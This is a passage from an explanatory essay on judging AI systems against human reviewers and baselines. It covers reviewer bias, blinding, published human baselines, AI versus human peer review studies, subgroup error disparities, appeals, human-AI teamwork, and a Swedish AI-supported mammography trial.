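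The experiments are weaker evidence about AI in particular, because no group of physicians received the same labels from a human source. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public without describing the classification as the work of an AI, so people may trust labels whatever their source. The participants were also recruits from an online platform who said they were doctors. They knew nothing about the disease, so they had some reason to follow the only guidance available. That could justify how they treated the first few patients, but it hardly justifies rating a useless drug at 67.6 after seeing 60 patients.

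Other evidence suggests that people give AI too little weight. In an online fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), people responded too little to an AI's predictions, largely because they were overconfident in their own judgement. They also made less effort when the AI was confident. A reviewer could therefore dismiss the AI in one dispute and accept its answer without much thought in the next. The direction of the bias varies with the task and the kind of error, so an evaluator has to measure it in each review.

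### Separating correction from persuasion

The simplest precaution is to have reviewers decide before they see anyone else's answer. Vinas and colleagues mention this option for doctors who work with AI. In a case review, the reviewer would first record a verdict from the evidence alone. If the evaluator wants to test the model's arguments, the reviewer would then read them and record a second verdict. Keeping both verdicts shows in which cases the arguments changed the reviewer's mind, as it did in the Redgrave study.

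Blinding works less well when the reviewer sees the reasons for each decision, because a model's explanations may be longer or more fluent than a person's notes. The evaluator can hide the reasons, or rewrite both sides' reasons in the same format and length. The evaluator can also ask reviewers afterwards to guess which answers came from the model. If they guess correctly much more than half the time, the blinding has failed.

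To find out what the arguments themselves do, the evaluator needs more than one kind of second look:

| What the reviewer sees the second time | What a changed verdict could reflect |
|---|---|
| The case alone | Inconsistency, or a more careful reading |
| The case with the model's reasons | The same, plus correction or persuasion |
| The case with plausible reasons for an answer known to be wrong | Inconsistency or persuasion, but not correction |

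Suppose a reviewer changes 2% of verdicts after rereading the case and 7% after also reading the model's reasons. The reasons then account for about 5 points. If equally plausible arguments for wrong answers also change 7% of the reviewer's correct verdicts, the evaluator has little reason to treat the changes as corrections. If those arguments change only 2%, the reviewer is probably using the model's reasons to correct real mistakes. The evaluator should randomly assign cases to be reread with or without the model's reasons, so that one group isn't harder than the other.

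Challenges also need to go in both directions. In the Redgrave study, the expert would have seen the AI's reasons both for rejecting documents he had accepted and for accepting documents he had rejected. Cameron recommends both this and using an independent expert who ranks above the original one. A fuller test would also give the reviewer the human team's reasons when the team disagreed with the expert, since otherwise the reviewer sees only the AI's reasons.

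An independent second reviewer should see neither the earlier verdict nor the arguments that led to it. If this reviewer received the ten changed documents, mixed with others that the expert had not changed, and marked most of the ten as responsive, that would support the view that the changes were corrections. Adding more reviewers helps much less if they all share the same bias. In the running example, a majority of three even-handed reviewers, each right 80% of the time, would credit the model with about 130 disputes, close to the correct 135. A majority of three who favour the person, each right in 65% of the disputes the model should win and 95% of those the person should win, would credit the model with only about 98, and the person would still win.

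To detect a shared bias, the evaluator can mix in disputes whose answers are already known from a biopsy, a database log or another impartial source. If the person was right in 40 of these and the model in another 40, the reviewer who favours the person would be expected to judge 38 of the first group correctly and 26 of the second, a difference too large to attribute to chance. These cases should be as difficult as the others, since a reviewer may be fair about obvious mistakes but favour one side when the evidence is weak.

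The same accuracy rates can be used to correct the count. If the reviewer is right in a share s of the disputes that the model should win and a share t of those that the person should win, then

model's true wins = [credited wins − (1 − t) × all disputes] ÷ (s + t − 1)

For the reviewer who reversed the result, this gives (92 − 0.05 × 220) ÷ (0.65 + 0.95 − 1) = 81 ÷ 0.60 = 135, which is correct. But if the evaluator overestimated s as 75%, the answer would be about 116, and the model's lead would shrink from 50 cases to about 11.

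The evaluator can calculate these rates from later outcomes, such as the cancer diagnoses in the breast screening study, without relying on another person's opinion. The evaluator should tabulate the cases by who was right and how the reviewer decided, because the physicians' experience suggests that people don't reliably notice such patterns as they work. Some outcomes may be missing, as with the bail decisions. If doctors investigate only the patients whom the reviewer decided to recall, missed illnesses may take years to appear.

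## Human performance as the bar for automated systems

Even with a trustworthy reviewer, an evaluator must decide how good a system has to be before anyone relies on it. The usual requirement is that it perform at least as well as people. Human performance then serves as the minimum standard rather than the source of correct answers, and that standard depends heavily on which people the evaluator chooses.

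In the running example, the model beats the person but would lose to a majority vote of three such people with independent errors. Someone could truthfully report either result as a comparison with "human performance".

The choice of human baseline should depend on what would happen without the system. If two radiologists would otherwise read each mammogram and colleagues would settle their disagreements, that whole procedure is the baseline. In a region with no radiologists, a mediocre system may be much better than nothing. A claim that AI is "superhuman" requires a comparison with the best specialists, who should have their usual tools, enough time and all the information they would have at work.

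### What published baselines leave out

In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) used research on measurement and AI evaluation to recommend how to design, run and report human baselines. They turned these recommendations into a checklist and applied it to 115 baselines for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. They found that the methods were generally not rigorous enough to measure differences between people and models reliably, and that researchers documented too little of what they had done. Wei and colleagues conclude that such baselines can't support the common claims of superhuman performance.

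A careless baseline can be too low or too high, so this doesn't mean that the models were worse than people. Bored volunteers lower the baseline, and reporting only the best of a few participants raises it. Small samples also make it unreliable. Suppose people's scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points. The average of five people has a 95% interval of about 12 points either way, so a model that beats it by 5 points has not clearly beaten people in general. With 50 people, the interval shrinks to about 3 points either way.

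The *HumanVQA* audit of image benchmarks found that 47 of the 49 benchmarks with a human baseline reported a score, but only one gave the resolution of the screen that people used. On a poor screen, someone may miss a small detail and fail a question they could otherwise answer easily. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to report how they recruited people and how the human test differed from the model's. It asks developers without a human baseline to explain why and offer another point of reference.

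### How much individual reviewers differ

Police forces often use software to find possible matches for a face and leave the final decision to a person. How good a safeguard this is depends on the person. *The influence of face recognition ability and race* (Dobolyi, Greenspan and colleagues, 2026) compared human and software judgements of how similar faces looked. According to CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026), the researchers gave a standard face-recognition test to nearly 4,000 people, whose ability varied widely, and examined six commercial and open-source systems.

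The people who did best on the test tended to agree most with the software. The University of Notre Dame's *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are?* puts the difference at 15% or more, depending on the system. This is good evidence that the software detects real similarities, because people's test scores didn't depend on the software's answers.

It is weaker evidence that strong recognisers would catch the software's mistakes. Someone who compares faces much as the software does may be fooled by the same lookalikes. A police force that chose its best recognisers as reviewers would probably make better decisions, but those reviewers might also share more of the software's errors.

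Abbasi, one of the researchers, told the University of Notre Dame that if AI is the benchmark, a large part of the population isn't very good at recognising faces. That assumes the software is right, the reverse of the usual mistake of assuming people are. Dobolyi gives more useful advice in CU Boulder Today, saying that organisations should test their reviewers as they would test a model, because the average person "may not be better than a specific model".

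### Two comparisons of peer review

In peer review, researchers criticise one another's papers, usually to help a journal decide what to publish. Two studies from 2026 compared AI reviews with human ones and reached different conclusions, partly because they involved different people and used different definitions of "better".

King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, deliberately chose a strong human baseline. Their human reviews came from rapidPeer, a service started at Harvard that pays carefully chosen experts to help researchers improve their drafts. The experts wrote 134 reviews of 124 papers. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of their review as high or very high.

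Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same papers under two conditions. In one it had only the manuscript and the experts' instructions, and in the other it had a purpose-built prompt and web search. GPT-5.5 then compared the human and AI reviews blind, on topics it had already chosen as relevant to each paper. King and Worthington report that GPT-5.5 ranked the AI review higher in 87% to 100% of pairs, overall and in every area. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that former editors of major journals, who also judged a sample of pairs blind, preferred the AI reviews in a large majority of cases. The AI reviews also contained incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate.

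An AI judge might prefer AI prose, so King and Worthington also tested the judge on human reviews rewritten in the AI's style. The former editors are a more independent check, though experienced editors may recognise AI writing even when it is unlabelled. The human and AI reviewers also had slightly different information, because only the humans could open supplementary files.

"Better" in this study means better feedback on a draft. Reviewers had instructions not to focus on whether a paper was suitable for a particular journal, and King and Worthington did not measure whether the resulting revisions improved the papers. Editors could prefer a thorough list of suggestions that make little difference.

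In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists who knew the relevant fields rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists decided whether each criticism was correct, whether a correct one was significant, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. A criticism counted as "fully positive" if it got the top rating on all three. The scientists also named the best and worst human reviewer of each paper, which gave two human baselines.

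| Reviewer | Correct criticisms | Fully positive criticisms |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 36.2% |

All three models were correct less often than the best human and more often than the worst, although their leads over the worst could be due to chance. All three scored higher than the best human on the combined measure, but only GPT-5.2's lead was statistically significant.

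That lead partly reflects the rules. Kim and colleagues told the models to raise at most five major problems per paper, while human reviewers could list as many points as they liked, including typos. They regard the limit as a handicap for the AI, but it probably helps the AI when the score is a percentage, because every minor remark lowers a human reviewer's share of significant criticisms. The top-rated humans received more fully positive ratings in total, 544 to GPT-5.2's 259.

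The scientists could tell which reviewers were AI because their forms labelled them, and the AI criticisms also had a distinctive layout with quotations as evidence. Distrust of AI could have lowered the models' scores, and the neat layout could have raised them. The models' lead also came largely from their significance ratings, on which scientists agreed least. When two scientists rated the same criticism, they chose the same level of significance only 60% of the time.

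The studies appear to conflict on accuracy. The AI made fewer incorrect claims than the experts in one study, but more than the best reviewers in the other. King and Worthington used a newer model, different papers and a different way of checking claims, and any of these could explain the difference.

Comparing reviewers one at a time also doesn't measure how well they work as a panel. Journals often ask several people to review a paper because they notice different things, so an AI could be better than every member of a panel and still be a poor replacement for the panel. When Kim and colleagues paired criticisms by different reviewers of the same paper, about 3% of the human pairs made the same point, compared with 21% of the AI pairs. One AI reviewer raised about as many of a person's criticisms as a second person did (27% and 26%), so replacing one member of a panel with an AI would reduce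 variety only a little. But three AI reviewers together raised only 46% of the human criticisms.

### Mistakes in applying the bar

An evaluator can reject a good system because it departs from what people usually do. In the study by Kim and colleagues, GPT-5.2 criticized a particle-physics paper for not giving outsiders enough detail to reproduce its analysis. The expert agreed that the details were missing but called the criticism irrelevant, because researchers at CERN normally keep such material in-house. The scientists' most common complaint about the AI reviewers was that they ignored such norms. Ignoring a norm will often be a real weakness, but an outsider could reasonably think that the norm is the problem, and asking more physicists from the same field would not settle the question.

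People also make mistakes, but that helps excuse an automated system's errors only if people make about as many, of about the same seriousness. Even then, a model's recurring error can harm patients in every hospital that uses the model, while a doctor's bad habit harms only that doctor's patients.

A comparison of totals also leaves out who bears the errors. Suppose the 1,000 cases in the running example are people, of whom 800 belong to one group and 200 to another:

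| | Larger group (800) | Smaller group (200) | All (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human errors | 120 (15%) | 30 (15%) | 150 (15%) |
| Model errors | 40 (5%) | 60 (30%) | 100 (10%) |
| Disputes in which the model is right | 114 | 21 | 135 |
| Disputes in which the human is right | 34 | 51 | 85 |

The model makes a third fewer errors than the human overall, but its error rate in the smaller group is twice the human's. If the errors are independent within each group, the model is still right in 135 disputes and the human in 85, so a case review that didn't record people's groups would not reveal the problem. Within the smaller group, the human is right in 51 disputes and the model in 21. McNemar's formula gives 12.5 for those counts, so a split that uneven is very unlikely to be due to chance.

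Using the model for the larger group and the person for the smaller one would leave 70 errors, fewer than either makes alone. A hospital could do this if the groups were scans from two types of machine. But if the groups were two races, deciding by race who gets a human decision would raise legal and moral objections unrelated to the number of errors.

Cohen, Babic and colleagues (2023), in *How AI can learn from the law*, describe a real case of concentrated errors. A hospital algorithm used the cost of patients' care as a measure of how much care they needed. Black patients had cost less than equally ill white patients, so the algorithm recommended fewer resources for them. The problem may be visible only when someone examines many decisions together.

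### Does human error justify removing people?

People's mistakes are a reason to look for something better, but they aren't enough to justify letting a model decide alone. It would also have to be true that the model makes fewer or less harmful errors on the cases it will actually handle, that no combination of person and model does better, and that only correctness matters in the decision.

The last condition is often not met. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, accepts that AI may be able to do a human reviewer's job of improving papers, but argues that deciding what to publish still needs an accountable editor. Defendants need to be able to challenge the evidence against them, however accurate it is. In State v. Arteaga, a New Jersey case that the University of Notre Dame mentions, a court ordered a police department to disclose the design of its face-recognition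 software so that the defendant could challenge the evidence.

Some decisions also depend on what people value. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026) points out that even a tool that only shows reviewers which checks a paper has passed will reward researchers for passing those checks. They may then neglect better theory or exploratory work. The field has to choose how much good theory should count, and a tool can't be more accurate about that choice than an editor.

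This does not mean that a person has to approve every decision. Someone who only signs off on a model's answers may add little except delay, and someone with the power to overrule an AI can discard its best findings, as the British arbitrators did.

Cohen and colleagues propose that the AI decide first and that people review its decisions only on appeal. This would take far less expert time than checking every decision. It would also give those affected a say, and their appeals could reveal facts that the model lacks. For example, an algorithm that allocates kidneys may sensibly consider distance, but a human reviewer could make an exception for a patient in Hawaii because it is unusually far from most donors.

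Cohen and colleagues model their design for appeals against AI decisions on the courts. When an appeal is purely about accuracy, such as whether to flag a spot on an X-ray, the reviewer might overturn the AI only for a clear error. When it is about fairness, the reviewer would consider the case from scratch. A fee could discourage frivolous appeals, and free assistants could help people who would struggle to make their case. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that there is little direct evidence on how well different arrangements work.

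Appeals are a poor way to measure a system's errors. A woman whose cancer the AI has missed has no reason to appeal against a normal result. People also differ in how readily they complain. Suppose that in the example above, half of the 40 people wronged in the larger group appeal, but only a tenth of the 60 in the smaller group do. The organisation would receive 20 justified appeals from the larger group and 6 from the smaller one, and might wrongly conclude that the system had wronged more people in the larger group. It would still need to audit a random sample of decisions.

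The reviewer of an appeal will also usually know what the AI decided. In the experiments reported in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, people judged legal cases more accurately if they gave their verdict before seeing a mistaken AI assessment. Reviewers could likewise record their own view before seeing the AI's decision.

### Testing people and AI together

If people will work with a system, testing it alone gives only part of the information needed to evaluate it. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, another ICML paper, that evaluators should measure how much better people do with an AI than without one. One of their reasons is that benchmarks built around outperforming humans encourage developers to replace people. This reason rests on a view of what AI should be for, so someone who welcomes replacement could reject it.

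Their argument about measurement doesn't depend on that view. They cite research by Bansal and colleagues showing that improving an AI's own accuracy can make a human-AI team perform worse, because people find it harder to judge when to trust the AI.

In the running example, the person and the model agree on 780 cases and are right on 765 of them. If the team keeps those answers, its accuracy depends on how it settles the other 220. The model alone is right in 135 of these disputes, so the team does better than the model only if it settles more than 135, or 61%, correctly. A team that tossed a coin for each dispute would get about 875 cases right in total, compared with 900 for the model alone and 985 for a team that settled every dispute correctly.

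The performance of real human-AI teams varies just as much. Kulveit and colleagues mention a study in which people and AI together assessed systematic reviews with 89% to 96% accuracy, better than either alone. They also cite findings that an AI teammate often reduces coordination, communication and trust.

They would keep tests of AI alone for quick screening, use simulated users for early work on collaboration, and test real people with systems that are close to release. As a first experiment, they suggest comparing four conditions on real software problems: a programmer alone, the AI alone, both working at the same time, and both working separately on a shared task. The evaluators would measure the number and quality of solutions, the time taken, whether people accepted the right suggestions, and whether they got better at working without the AI.

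Full tests with real users are slow, and their results depend on how skilled those users are with AI. Simulated users are a limited substitute because they probably lack much of the tiredness and bias of real ones. Kulveit and colleagues are right to reserve the full tests for systems that people are about to use.

### Comparing outcomes in a randomised trial

A randomised trial can avoid much of the difficulty of choosing a baseline. Researchers randomly assign people to the new procedure or the usual one and compare what happens to the two groups, so nobody has to decide who was right about any particular case. The control group is the human baseline, with professionals working under normal conditions.

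The best example of using human performance as the bar is MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reported its main result in January 2026. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI system's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and the system marked suspicious areas for them.

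| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 12% fewer of them with AI (82 compared with 93), a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.41). The trial's more important result is that the AI procedure is not much worse than screening without AI. The researchers had set a limit of 20% more interval cancers, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. Even 18% more would mean only about one extra interval cancer for every 3,200 women. The radiologists' reading work fell by 44% with AI.

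Sensitivity rose significantly, and the gain was consistent across ages and levels of breast density. But this measure divides the cancers found at screening by those cancers plus the interval cancers, so it goes up whenever screening finds more. The published figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers with AI.

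Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers at the start, so many of the extra cancers detected were probably tumours that a later screening would have found. Finding them early is useful if early treatment helps. Others may have been growing so slowly that they would never have caused harm, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily. Following both groups through later rounds of screening would help to show how many there were of each kind.

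The trial tested a way of combining radiologists with AI, so it can't show how the AI would perform alone. The British arbitration study, which used different software in a different screening programme, found no clear gain in detection. This difference in results is a good reason to run a trial of the exact arrangement a clinic intends to use.
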